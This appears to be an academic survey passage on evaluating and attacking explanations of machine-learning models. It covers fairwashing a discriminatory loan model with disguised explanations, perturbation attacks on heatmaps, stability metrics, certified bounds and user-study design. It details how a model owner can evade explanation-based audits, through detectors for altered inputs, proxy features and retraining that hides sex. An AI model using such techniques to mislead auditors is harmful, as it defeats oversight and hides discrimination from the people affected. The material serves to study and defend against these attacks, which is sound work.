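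A fidelity score computed on the same altered files would not expose the disguise, because the model uses the innocent feature on those files. Checking whether the explanation agrees with the model on real applicants would expose the disguise if the innocent feature were unrelated to sex. But the bank could combine both tricks by choosing an innocent feature that also stands in for sex.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's applicants are 500 women, 475 of whom work part-time, and 500 men, 475 of whom work full-time. The disguised model refuses every woman whose file looks real, but when files look altered, it refuses part-time workers. The bank says the model refuses part-time workers.

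| Files used for the comparison | Agreement between explanation and model |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 real applicants | 95% |
| Altered files that the model recognises as altered | 100% |
| The 50 real applicants who are part-time men or full-time women | 0% |

Both standard scores look excellent, but the 50 unusual applicants expose the hidden discrimination because they are real people for whom hours and sex lead to different decisions. The bank could program its detector to treat them as altered, but it would then have to judge them by hours and so discriminate less. This check needs enough unusual applicants, and there are none when hours are a perfect proxy for sex.

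Altered inputs also distort scores when nobody is cheating. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that looks for security flaws in computer code. Deleting the 20% of words that two established methods ranked highest lowered the network's score by about 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. The random deletions affected the network more because of how they damaged the code, even though a random choice of words explains nothing.

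The filling that replaces deleted pixels can decide which explanation method looks best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' deletion ranking depended heavily on the filling. They prove that the problem arises even for a weighted sum. For the score 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, setting x₁ to zero changes the score by 0.3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 2, so x₂ looks more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature instead makes x₁ look more important, because noise in x₁ changes the score three times as much. Neither result is wrong, but they favour different explanation methods.

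Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the network's training data. Methods that quickly made the image look normal again did well regardless of the filling. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles strange images more than how well the heatmaps describe its use of ordinary ones.

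### Attempts at repair

Most repairs try to keep the altered inputs realistic, but none has removed the dilemma.

**Filtering out suspicious cases.** *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defence that detects an attack from outputs that are anomalous given the input, then corrects the explanation. The defence weakened the attack by Slack and colleagues on several real datasets. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its altered copies are more realistic. In 2025, *SHLIME* included a plot in which LIME's altered copies were still clearly separate from the real Florida records, so the weakness remained. Filtering is also inherently limited, because keeping only the more realistic cases leaves fewer in which sex and its stand-in differ.

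Filling deleted regions with natural-looking content from an image generator can give a correct heatmap a bad score. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The heatmap correctly marks the snow and the program deletes it, but the generator paints in more snow, so the evidence never leaves the picture. They instead compute, for each network, a filling image that produces zero activity just before the last layer. It removed information more effectively than existing fillings while staying closer to the training data, though it did not eliminate the trade-off between the two. Because this image depends on the network under test, whoever trains the network may be able to influence it as well.

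ROAR deletes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new network on the result, so incomplete inputs are normal for that network. But the new network's accuracy does not show which features the original network used. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that ROAR, insertion and deletion still ranked explanation methods differently.

Xu-Darme and colleagues restrict the test to tiny changes, roughly equal in size to turning one pixel from white to black. They compare the change that the heatmap predicts with the network's actual response and divide the error by the size of that response. To test the scores, they used Fake-CAM, a useless heatmap that marks the whole picture except the top left corner. One common score is the average drop in the output when only the highlighted region is kept. Fake-CAM came first on this score, with a drop of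 0.00 against 0.18 for Grad-CAM, because it kept almost the entire picture. On their own score, Fake-CAM's error was 1.55 and Grad-CAM's was 0.00.

That repair suits honest developers better than auditors of a dishonest bank, because small changes measure the model's slopes, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* showed that a bank can manipulate those slopes.

He and colleagues retrain a network so that a small pattern on the image triggers a chosen label, saving copies at intervals during training. As the network responds more strongly to the pattern, a good heatmap should mark more of it. In one example, the correlation between the strength of the response and the amount marked was 0.979 for simple gradients and 0.607 for LIME. The training data include images with the pattern, so these are not unfamiliar inputs for the network. The test shows which methods can find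 a planted pattern, but it cannot show whether the bank's own model uses sex.

Researchers who build the model themselves can avoid the dilemma, but an outside auditor has to combine imperfect tests. One such test checks whether the explanation agrees with the model on applicants with an unusual combination of sex and work record.

### Overlap with boxes that people draw

Many papers evaluate a heatmap by checking whether it marks the object in the picture. In the Pointing Game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object, and

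accuracy = hits / (hits + misses).

A related score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area the highlighted region and the box share by the total area they cover together. If the region has 40 cells, the box has 50 and they share 30, IoU is 30/60 = 0.5.

These scores measure plausibility, because the box records where a person thinks the evidence is. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. Both scores would count a heatmap that correctly marks the road as a miss and one that wrongly marks only the car as a hit. An attacker who shifts a heatmap from the cue a model uses to the object people expect would therefore improve both scores.

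Xu-Darme and colleagues made a similar comparison using maps of where people looked in 50 photographs. The method that best matched people's gaze did not do best in the deletion test. They also tested a map that was the same for every picture, a bright spot in the centre, which uses neither the picture nor the network. Its correlation with human gaze was 0.35, higher than that of five of the seven real methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.28. People tend to look at the centre, and photographers tend to put the subject there.

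Reporting such overlap as explanation quality is therefore misleading unless the researcher knows that the network uses what is inside the box. If she has planted a watermark that the network must use and draws the box around it, the same formula measures fidelity. For text, *ERASER* scores agreement with human highlights separately from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure fidelity. High overlap with human expectations may also make a false explanation harder to notice, which concerns the third link.

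## Measuring stability automatically

Unlike a fidelity score, a stability score compares two explanations, one for the original input or model and one for a slightly altered version. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing what the model really does. It measures whether the explanation changed and by how much, which is only the first step from a manipulated explanation to a changed decision.

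### Scores that compare two explanations

Top-k overlap is the share of the k strongest features that two explanations have in common:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k,

where A and B are the two sets of strongest features. If the five largest weights in the loan model's explanation include three of the same features before and after retraining, the top-5 overlap is 0.6. Two unrelated rankings of d features overlap by k/d on average, so with 20 features chance alone gives 0.25.

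Rank correlations use the whole ordering. If feature i has rank Rᵢ in one explanation and Rᵢ′ in the other, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(Rᵢ − Rᵢ′)² / (d(d² − 1)).

Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of features and counts the pairs that keep their order (C) and the pairs that reverse it (D):

τ = (C − D) / (d(d − 1)/2).

Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations both equal 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses Kendall's for single explanations, because it reacts more to local swaps, and Spearman's for overall trends.

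Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ can both stay high despite the change that matters most. Suppose the loan model has 20 features and sex has the largest weight. After retraining, sex drops to last place and the other 19 features keep their order. The squared rank differences add up to 19² + 19 = 380, so ρ is 0.71. Only 19 of the 190 pairs reverse, so τ is 0.80. Mikriukov and colleagues count an explanation as stable when τ is at least 0.7, so the bank's explanation would pass. An auditor who cares about one feature should also report that feature's rank.

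For heatmaps, researchers often use structural similarity, or SSIM, which engineers developed to compare pictures:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)).

Here μ is the mean of each map, σ² is its variance, and σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical maps score 1. Software usually computes SSIM in many small windows and averages the results.

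How severe an attack looks can depend on the score used. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) attacked the integrated gradients of an ordinarily trained network. The explanation kept almost half of its strongest pixels (a top-k overlap of 0.47) but little of its pixel ordering (a Kendall correlation of 0.17).

### A heatmap that moves by one column

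In an example heatmap of 8 by 8 pixels, five pixels in the fourth column have the value 1 and all others are 0. An attack moves the five 1s one column to the right. The table compares the two maps before and after a slight blur, made by twice replacing every pixel with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. Cosine similarity, the last score, is 1 when the two maps' values are proportional and 0 when no pixel is nonzero in both.

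| Score | Original maps | Blurred maps |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation (tied pixels share a rank) | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| SSIM (one window over the whole map) | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.84 |

The two maps look unrelated on all four scores before blurring, but three of the scores are high afterward. Top-5 overlap stays at zero because each blurred map still peaks in its own column, but a top-15 overlap on the blurred maps would be 0.67.

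Which result is right depends on what the two columns show. If one shows a tumour and the other shows the healthy tissue beside it, a score of zero is fair. If both cross the same cracked wall, the attack has achieved very little, and only a study with people can show whether they read the two maps differently.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran into this problem in their own attacks. They measured how far a heatmap's centre of mass moved and found that this distance matched the visible change better than rank correlation or top-1,000 overlap did. Random noise scrambled the ranking of individual pixels without much altering the overall shape of the map. They judged the visible change themselves, without participants, but their finding is still a good reason to report displacement alongside overlap. In the example above, the centre moves by exactly one column.

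### Random changes and deliberate ones

All of these scores compare one pair of explanations. To describe the stability of a case, a researcher also has to decide which altered inputs to try. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed searching the neighbourhood of an input x for the altered version x′ that changes the explanation φ most in proportion to its distance:

L(x) = the maximum of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within distance ε of x.

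This is a local Lipschitz estimate. Maximum sensitivity leaves out the division and records the largest change itself:

S(x) = the maximum of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ over all changes δ no larger than r.

The two scores can have different worst cases. Suppose one altered loan file is 0.1 away from the original and its weights differ by 5, while another is 0.5 away and its weights differ by 6. The first file has the larger ratio of weight change to distance, 50 against 12, but the second has the larger weight change. Neither score has a natural pass mark. Multiplying all weights by ten also multiplies both scores by ten, so explanation methods can only be compared if their weights are on a common scale.

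Some inputs, such as sex in the loan file, are categories and cannot be changed by a small amount. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each case only with real cases close to it, as they did with about 600 defendants in the Florida data. This is easy to compute but is a weaker test, because the nearby case that would reveal the most instability may not be in the dataset.

Many studies average over random noise instead of searching for a maximum. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to measurements of wines, beans and rice grains and recomputed the SHAP explanations of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The average Kendall correlation with the original explanation was 0.74 for wine, 0.82 for beans and 0.88 for rice. When they left out the half of the cases on which the trees disagreed most, the averages rose to 0.78, 0.94 and 0.97. These figures are useful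 for judging the effect of measurement error, and they suggest that explanations are least reliable where the trees disagree most.

Average stability scores are almost no use for measuring how well an explanation withstands an attacker, because the attacker chooses the change. If 999 of 1,000 small alterations to an image leave its heatmap unchanged and one moves it to the sky, the attacker will use that one, even though the average score is excellent.

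Ghorbani and colleagues explain why the gap can be so large. For a simple model whose score is g(w·x), where w is a list of weights, a change δ to the input alters each gradient by the proportion

(w·δ) × g″/g′.

Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out in the sum w·δ, but an attacker who knows w can choose the sign of each change so that they all add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if all the weights are the same size, the attacker's sum is about 388 times the typical sum from random changes. In this simple model all the gradients grow or shrink together, so their ranking stays the same, but in deeper networks the ranking can change.

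The same paper compares the effects of random noise and an attack of similar size on explanations that list the training images with the most influence on an output. Random noise lowered the rank correlation to about 0.8. The rankings before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, and on average only two of the original top five images stayed in the top five.

Xu-Darme and colleagues sampled 50 altered versions of each of 50 photographs in two ways. The average Lipschitz score for Grad-CAM was 0.01 with random samples and 1.79 with samples chosen to lower the network's output. The worst case is probably higher still, because the search targeted the output and not the heatmap.

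### What certified bounds add

When a search finds no damaging change, the explanation may still be unstable, because the search may have been poor. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 200 evaluations per case for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. The type of network can also make a search fail. Many networks use ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the slope of the heatmap has no slope to follow, and an auditor who tried only that attack would wrongly report that the explanation was robust. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation while building their attack, and the resulting images also worked against the original network.

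A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a stated size, including those that no known attack would find. Wang and Kong obtain one by replacing the attribution g(x) with h(x), its average over random points in a ball of radius r around x. If an attacker moves the input slightly, the old and new balls still overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can alter the average. The guarantee is

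cos(h(x), h(x′)) ≥ ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + M²V_U²/V_S²),

where cos is cosine similarity, M is an upper limit on the size of g, V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume of the parts that do not overlap. If MV_U/V_S is half of ‖h(x)‖, no permitted change can push the similarity below 0.89.

The guarantee requires heavy smoothing. By the paper's volume formula, the radius must be nearly 290 times the size of the attack for two balls around a 224-by-224 colour photograph to share half their volume. The guarantee also covers the smoothed explanation, not the ordinary one a bank might display.

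A single number for a whole heatmap can hide which parts of it are safe. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore certify each pixel separately. They label the top K% of pixels important and the rest unimportant, add random noise to the picture 100 times, and see how often each pixel keeps its label. A pixel earns a certificate if they can be confident that it keeps its label under more than 75% of the noise. The guarantee then holds for all changes up to

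R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10,

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the 75% threshold and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

That radius is less than a hundredth of the size of the largest change that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed. They limited the change in each colour value to 8 levels out of 255, and changing every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by that much gives a total change with a length of about 12, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even with such a small radius, most of the gradient-based heatmaps computed at the level of input pixels had almost no certified pixels. The best results at that level came from RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records the output, and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

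Both kinds of certificate apply only to altered inputs, so they don't protect against a bank that retrains its model or picks the most convenient explanation method.

### What a stable explanation can hide

An explanation that never changes, such as "application date" for every decision, has the best possible Lipschitz score, 0, but the regulator learns nothing from it.

Xu-Darme and colleagues confirmed this with Fake-CAM and the map that has the same bright spot in every picture. Both scored a perfect 0.00 under random and deliberately chosen changes, a score no real method reached. Certificates have the same weakness. Anani and colleagues computed simple gradients at the network's last layer, and the resulting maps had some of the highest certification rates even though they were nearly constant grid patterns that located the right object no better than chance.

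Xu-Darme and colleagues' fix is to check whether two explanations make compatible predictions. They treat each heatmap as a straight-line forecast of the output and compare the two forecasts halfway between the inputs. Suppose the output is 3x and the inputs are 0 and 1. The correct weight, 3, gives a forecast of 1.5 from both inputs. A constant weight of 0 gives forecasts of 0 and 3, and the mismatch shows that the weight is wrong. Fake-CAM scored worst under random changes, at 3.70, while no real method exceeded 0.59.

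A stable explanation can also be false in a less obvious way, by consistently omitting a feature the model uses. The retrained loan model's explanations omit sex for every applicant, and the weights they give other features may barely change between applicants. Pruthi and colleagues' models similarly gave little attention to the gender words they relied on.

Developers can train networks for stability. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, trained networks so that the gradient map resembles the picture. On a standard set of small photographs, top-k overlap under attack rose from 40% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.8%. Nothing suggests that the resulting heatmaps were false, but a developer could train for a high score and then wrongly present it as proof of honesty.

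The opposite error is to punish an explanation for changing when it should. For methods such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the output, Singh and colleagues show that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ the sum of |φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)| over all features i.

If an applicant's refusal score falls from 8 to 5, the shares must change by at least 3 in total, so requiring a smaller change would make the explanation wrong.

The basis for a model's output can also change while the output stays the same. In the planted-pattern test by He and colleagues, a stability score that compared explanations of the first and last copies of the network would rank methods that detect the pattern below those that don't.

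How much change is acceptable depends partly on the explanation's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that uses both the object and some background noise, where the useful noise differs from picture to picture. Someone debugging the classifier wants the explanation to show the noise, even though this makes it unstable, while someone learning about the objects needs the noise left out. A regulator checking for discrimination has needs closer to the debugger's. If the loan model uses sex only for applicants with high debts, she needs an explanation that changes when debts reach that level.

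### Ordinary variation between models

Suppose the bank retrains its model for a legitimate reason and the top-5 overlap between the old and new explanations is 0.6. That figure means little until we know how much explanations change when a model is retrained without any attempt to manipulate them.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform equally well on the same task. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks with the same design and data, varying only random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. They then compared the attributions of pairs of near-best networks that gave the same label to the same input.

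Those pairs often disagreed about which features mattered. On tables of data, changing the starting weights generally reduced overlap more than changing the order of examples. On images, the effects of the sources of randomness differed less. The networks' outputs also varied. On one set of small photographs, accuracy differed by only a fraction of a percentage point across most networks in a pool, yet at least two near-best networks gave different labels for up to about half of the test images.

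An auditor of the loan model could train 20 honest versions from different starting weights and compute the average overlap for each of the 190 pairs. If 95% of the pairs had an overlap above 0.4, the bank's 0.6 would be unremarkable and an overlap of 0.1 would need explaining. Neither result would prove whether the bank had manipulated the explanation. A bank could train 100 models honestly and submit the one whose explanation gives sex the least weight, much as Aïvodji and colleagues picked a favourable rule list from many. That model's overlap with the others might still be well within the ordinary range.

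The baseline has to match what the attacker changes. For an altered photograph, it is random noise of the same size, tested on the same network, because such noise alone can badly distort a heatmap. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the file, so it helps to run it twice on the original file and measure how far the two explanations differ.

### Recent attacks on images and sound

Attacks on inputs also make a claim about people, that nobody would notice the alteration. In recent work software has usually tested that claim. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, present an attack that needs only a network's outputs and explanations, with no access to its internal numbers. For a photograph of a dog, it finds the second most likely label, say cat, and takes the picture that the network most confidently calls a cat. It selects the features that contribute most to that label and blends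 them faintly into the dog photograph:

new value = (1 − α) × dog + α × cat,

with α between 0.03 and 0.15. The method takes one step, where earlier attacks took hundreds.

Pesce and colleagues describe the altered pictures as indistinguishable to the human eye, but they did not ask any viewers. Instead, they measured how well the attack was hidden by computing SSIM between the original and altered photographs, though SSIM is used elsewhere to measure damage to a heatmap. They acknowledge that visibility differs between people and deliberately included settings strong enough to be "quite visible".

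Their comparison with random noise gave mixed results. With α at 0.03 and 20% of the cat's positive features, the attack changed the integrated gradients of a vision transformer, a recent type of image network, by 49%, while noise changed them by 18%. On ResNet-18, an older network, with only 1% of the features, the attack changed them by 14% and noise by 17.5%. The ResNet-18 result matters because the settings that alter the fewest pixels are the most likely to escape notice.

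Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked detectors of AI-generated music. Their method adds noise to a recording and penalises any noise above a masking threshold, the level below which louder sounds in the music should drown it out. A second penalty keeps the detector's classification the same. They tested the method on 100 recordings and three detectors, with explanations produced by Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation.

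Six programs measured how close the altered recordings were to the originals, and no listeners took part. The programs' results conflict. On PESQ, whose maximum is 4.5, the method's median scores were between 3.77 and 4.43, well above the roughly 2.8 of a cruder attack. PEAQ grades differences from 0 (imperceptible) to −4 (very annoying), with −2 meaning slightly annoying. The median was −0.41 for one detector but −2.00 and −2.55 for the other two. By that measure, listeners would hear the alteration in typical recordings for two of the three detectors. For the detector with the worst PEAQ score, three of the six programs gave better scores to a rival attack that did not use a model of hearing.

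The damage to the explanations is also hard to judge. Kitłowski and colleagues combine it with sound quality in one score,

(1 − (C + T)/2) × Q,

where C is the cosine similarity of the two heatmaps, T is their top-10 overlap and Q is the sound quality from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the verdict changes. They report how the detectors and attacks rank on this score, but not the overlaps themselves. The ranking identifies one detector as the easiest to manipulate, but a reader cannot tell whether its heatmaps moved a little or a lot, and without a comparison to random noise of equal loudness, nobody can say how much of the movement the attack caused.

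## Designing a controlled user study of manipulated explanations

A controlled user study can test whether attacks like those on photographs and music change people's judgement. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, called arms, that differ only in the explanation they see. If regulators in one arm approve the loan model far more often than those in another, the explanation is the likely cause.

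### Which arms to include

The study needs at least two arms, one with an honest explanation and one with a manipulated explanation. Three more arms each rule out a different misreading of the result.

| Arm | In the loan example | What the researcher cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation | Weights from before the retraining | Whether the manipulation changed people's verdicts, or whether any explanation would have |
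| Manipulated explanation | Weights from after the retraining | Whether the attack has any effect |
| No explanation | The decisions alone | Whether the manipulated weights did harm or the honest ones helped |
| Uninformative explanation of equal polish | A chart in the same style that compares each applicant with the average applicant | Whether people respond to the content of the weights or to their professional look |
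| The real model | How often changing the sex entry reverses a decision | What informed people would decide, and so whether anyone was misled |

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested misleading explanations without comparing them with honest ones. The researchers told 162 participants that a smart labelling system predicted strokes, rain and water quality, but it guessed at random. One group saw only its predictions, while the other also saw explanations, for example that 86% of people with similar values were at low risk of a stroke. The figures were real, but the system had not used them. When participants disagreed with the system, the odds that they would switch to its prediction were about twice as high with an explanation. Honest explanations of a working system might have had the same effect, so the study can't show that people switched because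 the explanations were misleading.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not include an arm without an explanation. They drew random curves, added a peak or a valley to each, and asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify them. A heatmap marked the decisive stretch of the curve with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% accuracy, depending on the arm. At the two lowest levels, people did little better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that those heatmaps may have been merely useless or may have drawn attention away from the right place. A comparison with people who saw only the curves would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

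Without an arm that shows participants the AI's answer and no explanation, a researcher may credit the explanation with an effect of the answer. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of health-related statements, AI advice with a bad explanation changed people's beliefs roughly as much as advice with no explanation. Better explanations were more persuasive, but the quality of the explanation mattered much less than whether people received any advice.

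An uninformative explanation has to look as good as the others. Baer and colleagues gave all their heatmaps the same colours, noise and smoothing and moved only the marked region. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) asked questions about a short text and used a control that highlighted the AI's answer where it appeared in the text, without giving a reason for it. Participants did not find this significantly less helpful than highlights that other people had chosen to justify the answer.

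Few people could read a large network directly, so the last arm usually has to show how the model behaves, as the reversal rate does in the loan example.

### Crossing manipulation with correctness

A good study uses a two-by-two design, in which both right and wrong AI answers appear with both honest and manipulated explanations. Fan and colleagues tested only two of these four combinations, showing each participant 10 right answers with valid explanations and 30 wrong answers with persuasive ones.

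The invented figures below show why this is a problem. They give the share of people who accept the AI's answer in two scenarios.

| | Right answer, honest explanation | Right answer, manipulated explanation | Wrong answer, honest explanation | Wrong answer, manipulated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack works | 80% | 85% | 50% | 65% |
| The attack does nothing | 80% | 80% | 65% | 65% |

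A study that manipulates only the explanations of wrong answers measures only the first and last columns, which are 80% and 65% in both worlds. It therefore can't distinguish an attack that raises the acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points from one that has no effect. A careless reader might compare the two columns and conclude that manipulation lowers acceptance by 15 points, which is false in both worlds.

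Averaging results over the AI's right and wrong answers can hide the effects of explanations. In experiments with more than 1,500 people, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

Separate results for right and wrong answers also need careful interpretation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations significantly raised the share of people who followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode incorrect advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a statistically significant change. The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

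Researchers most often leave out the combination of a right answer and a bad explanation. Pafla and colleagues avoided it deliberately, and the simulated AI in the study by Baer and colleagues was always right. Yet a false explanation may be hardest to notice when the answer is right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which most people who saw a flawed explanation of a correct decision tried to reconcile the two instead of immediately doubting the decision. Someone could learn a false account of a model this way without making any mistakes.

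When people judge a whole model, they decide whether the model is acceptable, rather than whether one answer is right. The loan study therefore needs a second model that ignores sex, with weights from before and after the same retraining. If the retraining raises approval of both models equally, the new weights may just look more reassuring. If it raises approval only of the discriminatory model, it has hidden the discrimination from the regulators.

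### Choosing the task

Asking people to approve or reject a model comes closest to the regulator's job, but everything on the screen besides the explanation can also affect their verdict. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 participants rated classifiers for sale. A classifier trained on partly mislabelled pictures got median ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because participants could see that its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the one trained on misleading backgrounds, which got medians of 2 or 3, although most of them noticed that its heatmaps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture. A study of manipulation should show the same predictions in every arm, so that the predictions cannot cause differences in the verdicts.

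Asking people to name the features a model uses is a more direct test of what they took from the explanation. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people examples of a network's successes and failures. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps. Participants then named features that the network responded to and predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs. The share of named features that a heatmap could mark, such as ears or legs, was 84% with heatmaps and 55% without. Heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions only from 55% to 61%.

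People can evidently repeat what an explanation shows them without being able to use it. When the explanation has been manipulated, repeating it is already harmful, so researchers have to score answers against what the model actually does. Baer and colleagues scored answers this way, so a participant who accurately described a misplaced heatmap could still be marked wrong.

Asking people to predict the model's output on new cases tests whether they can apply what they have learned, but they may predict correctly for the wrong reason. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully correct predicted at least 16 of 20 outputs, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Because working hours can stand in for sex, the new cases in the loan study have to include part-time men and full-time women.

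**Accepting or rejecting a single output** is the natural task when the harm is a wrong decision. Sadeghi and colleagues asked people to make their own prediction, then showed them the system's and let them change their answer. This separates people whom the system influenced from those who already agreed with it. However, people disagreed with the system in only 473 of 1,296 judgements, and only those could reveal a switch, so the design needs many judgements. Committing to an answer first may also make people more stubborn than ordinary users, who often see the AI's answer straight away.

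### Testing what people learned after the explanation is gone

If an explanation stays on the screen during the test, people may copy from it without understanding anything. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by removing the explanations before the test. Its models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with almost 90% accuracy, while people manage about 60%. The participants therefore had few ideas of their own about how to spot a fake review, and what they learned had to come from the study.

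For each review, participants first guessed the model's prediction. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence or change its prediction, and could see the confidence change as they typed. Edits had to preserve the reviewer's experience of the hotel, so participants could change "my husband and I" to "we" but could not invent rude staff. Highlights marked the words that an explanation method identified as important in the training rounds, but not in the test rounds. One test review followed every two training reviews, because people in an earlier study had struggled to remember what they had learned until a test at the end.

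The study had 173 participants, with about 25 in each of seven arms. Two arms showed no explanations. One of these used a simple model that adds up word weights, and the other used BERT, a neural network for text. The results for BERT were as follows.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of the verdict | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points |
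| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| The same weights plus a list of 40 telling words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, so a study with only the prediction task would have found no significant benefit. The editing task revealed large differences. Integrated gradients helped while the highlights were visible, but almost all of the benefit disappeared once they were removed. People who had seen the list of telling words kept most of their advantage. The evidence for the word weights alone is weaker, since the range of plausible effects at test includes zero. The same is true of the simple model's own weights, although the paper's text describes that effect as significant.

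The edits also showed whether people paid attention to the highlights. If people had ignored the colours, about 20% of their edits would have fallen on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. With LIME, 67% of people's first word substitutions fell on those words, more than with any other method. Yet LIME gave no measurable benefit at test, which suggests that an explanation can guide what people do without teaching them anything true about the model.

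Arora and colleagues' method is well suited to testing manipulated explanations, though they did not use it for that. Regulators could study the retrained model's weights and then, with the weights hidden, change one entry in a refused woman's file to get her approved. A regulator who adds years of work has learned the bank's false account. The study would have to remove the live feedback, however. The hotel participants saw the model's response to about 225 different texts, and a regulator with that much access could discover on her own that the model uses sex.

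### Assigning people and cases

In a between-subjects design each person sees one arm, and in a within-subjects design each person sees several. A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. But someone who sees the loan model's weights from before and after retraining will notice that sex has disappeared from them, and no real regulator would see both sets.

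A common compromise is to show each participant one type of explanation but both right and wrong answers. Pafla and colleagues did this with four right and four wrong answers per participant. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, did the same with eight claims. Half the claims were true, and half the AI verdicts were right.

Cases that differ between arms can distort a comparison. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, the wrong answers sometimes differed between the human and machine explanations because people and the AI had made different mistakes. It is better to use the same cases in every arm. Arora and colleagues also divided their participants into five cohorts with different test reviews, so that the result would not depend on a few odd texts.

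### Practice, attention checks and exclusions

Practice teaches people how to read an unfamiliar chart, but feedback during practice also teaches them how far to trust it. Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 practice rounds and showed them the AI's real output after each one. Average accuracy was reliably above chance from the seventh round with fully correct heatmaps, but never in the other arms. Such feedback suits a study of learning. In a study of whether people fall for a manipulated explanation, practice should use a different model and give no feedback on whether the explanation was good.

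Showing participants more material does not always help. In pilot tests, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people given too many example pictures looked at only some of them, and that constant switching between kinds of object confused them. The team settled on 12 examples per question, two kinds of animal and a maximum of 40 minutes.

Attention checks meant to remove careless participants can also remove those who resist manipulation. Fan and colleagues warned participants whenever they left the survey page and excluded nine who left it more than five times. Someone who leaves the page may be reading email or looking up the answer because the explanation seems suspicious.

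Dropout can cause a large bias. Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 50 in each would approve the loan model, so the manipulation has no effect. In the manipulated arm, 20 of the people who would reject the model find the weights odd and quit. Approval among the remaining 80 is then 62.5%, and the attack appears to work. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited 261 people and analysed 162, and 91 of the 99 they removed had not finished. Losses like these bias the comparison between arms unless they are unrelated to which arm people were in.

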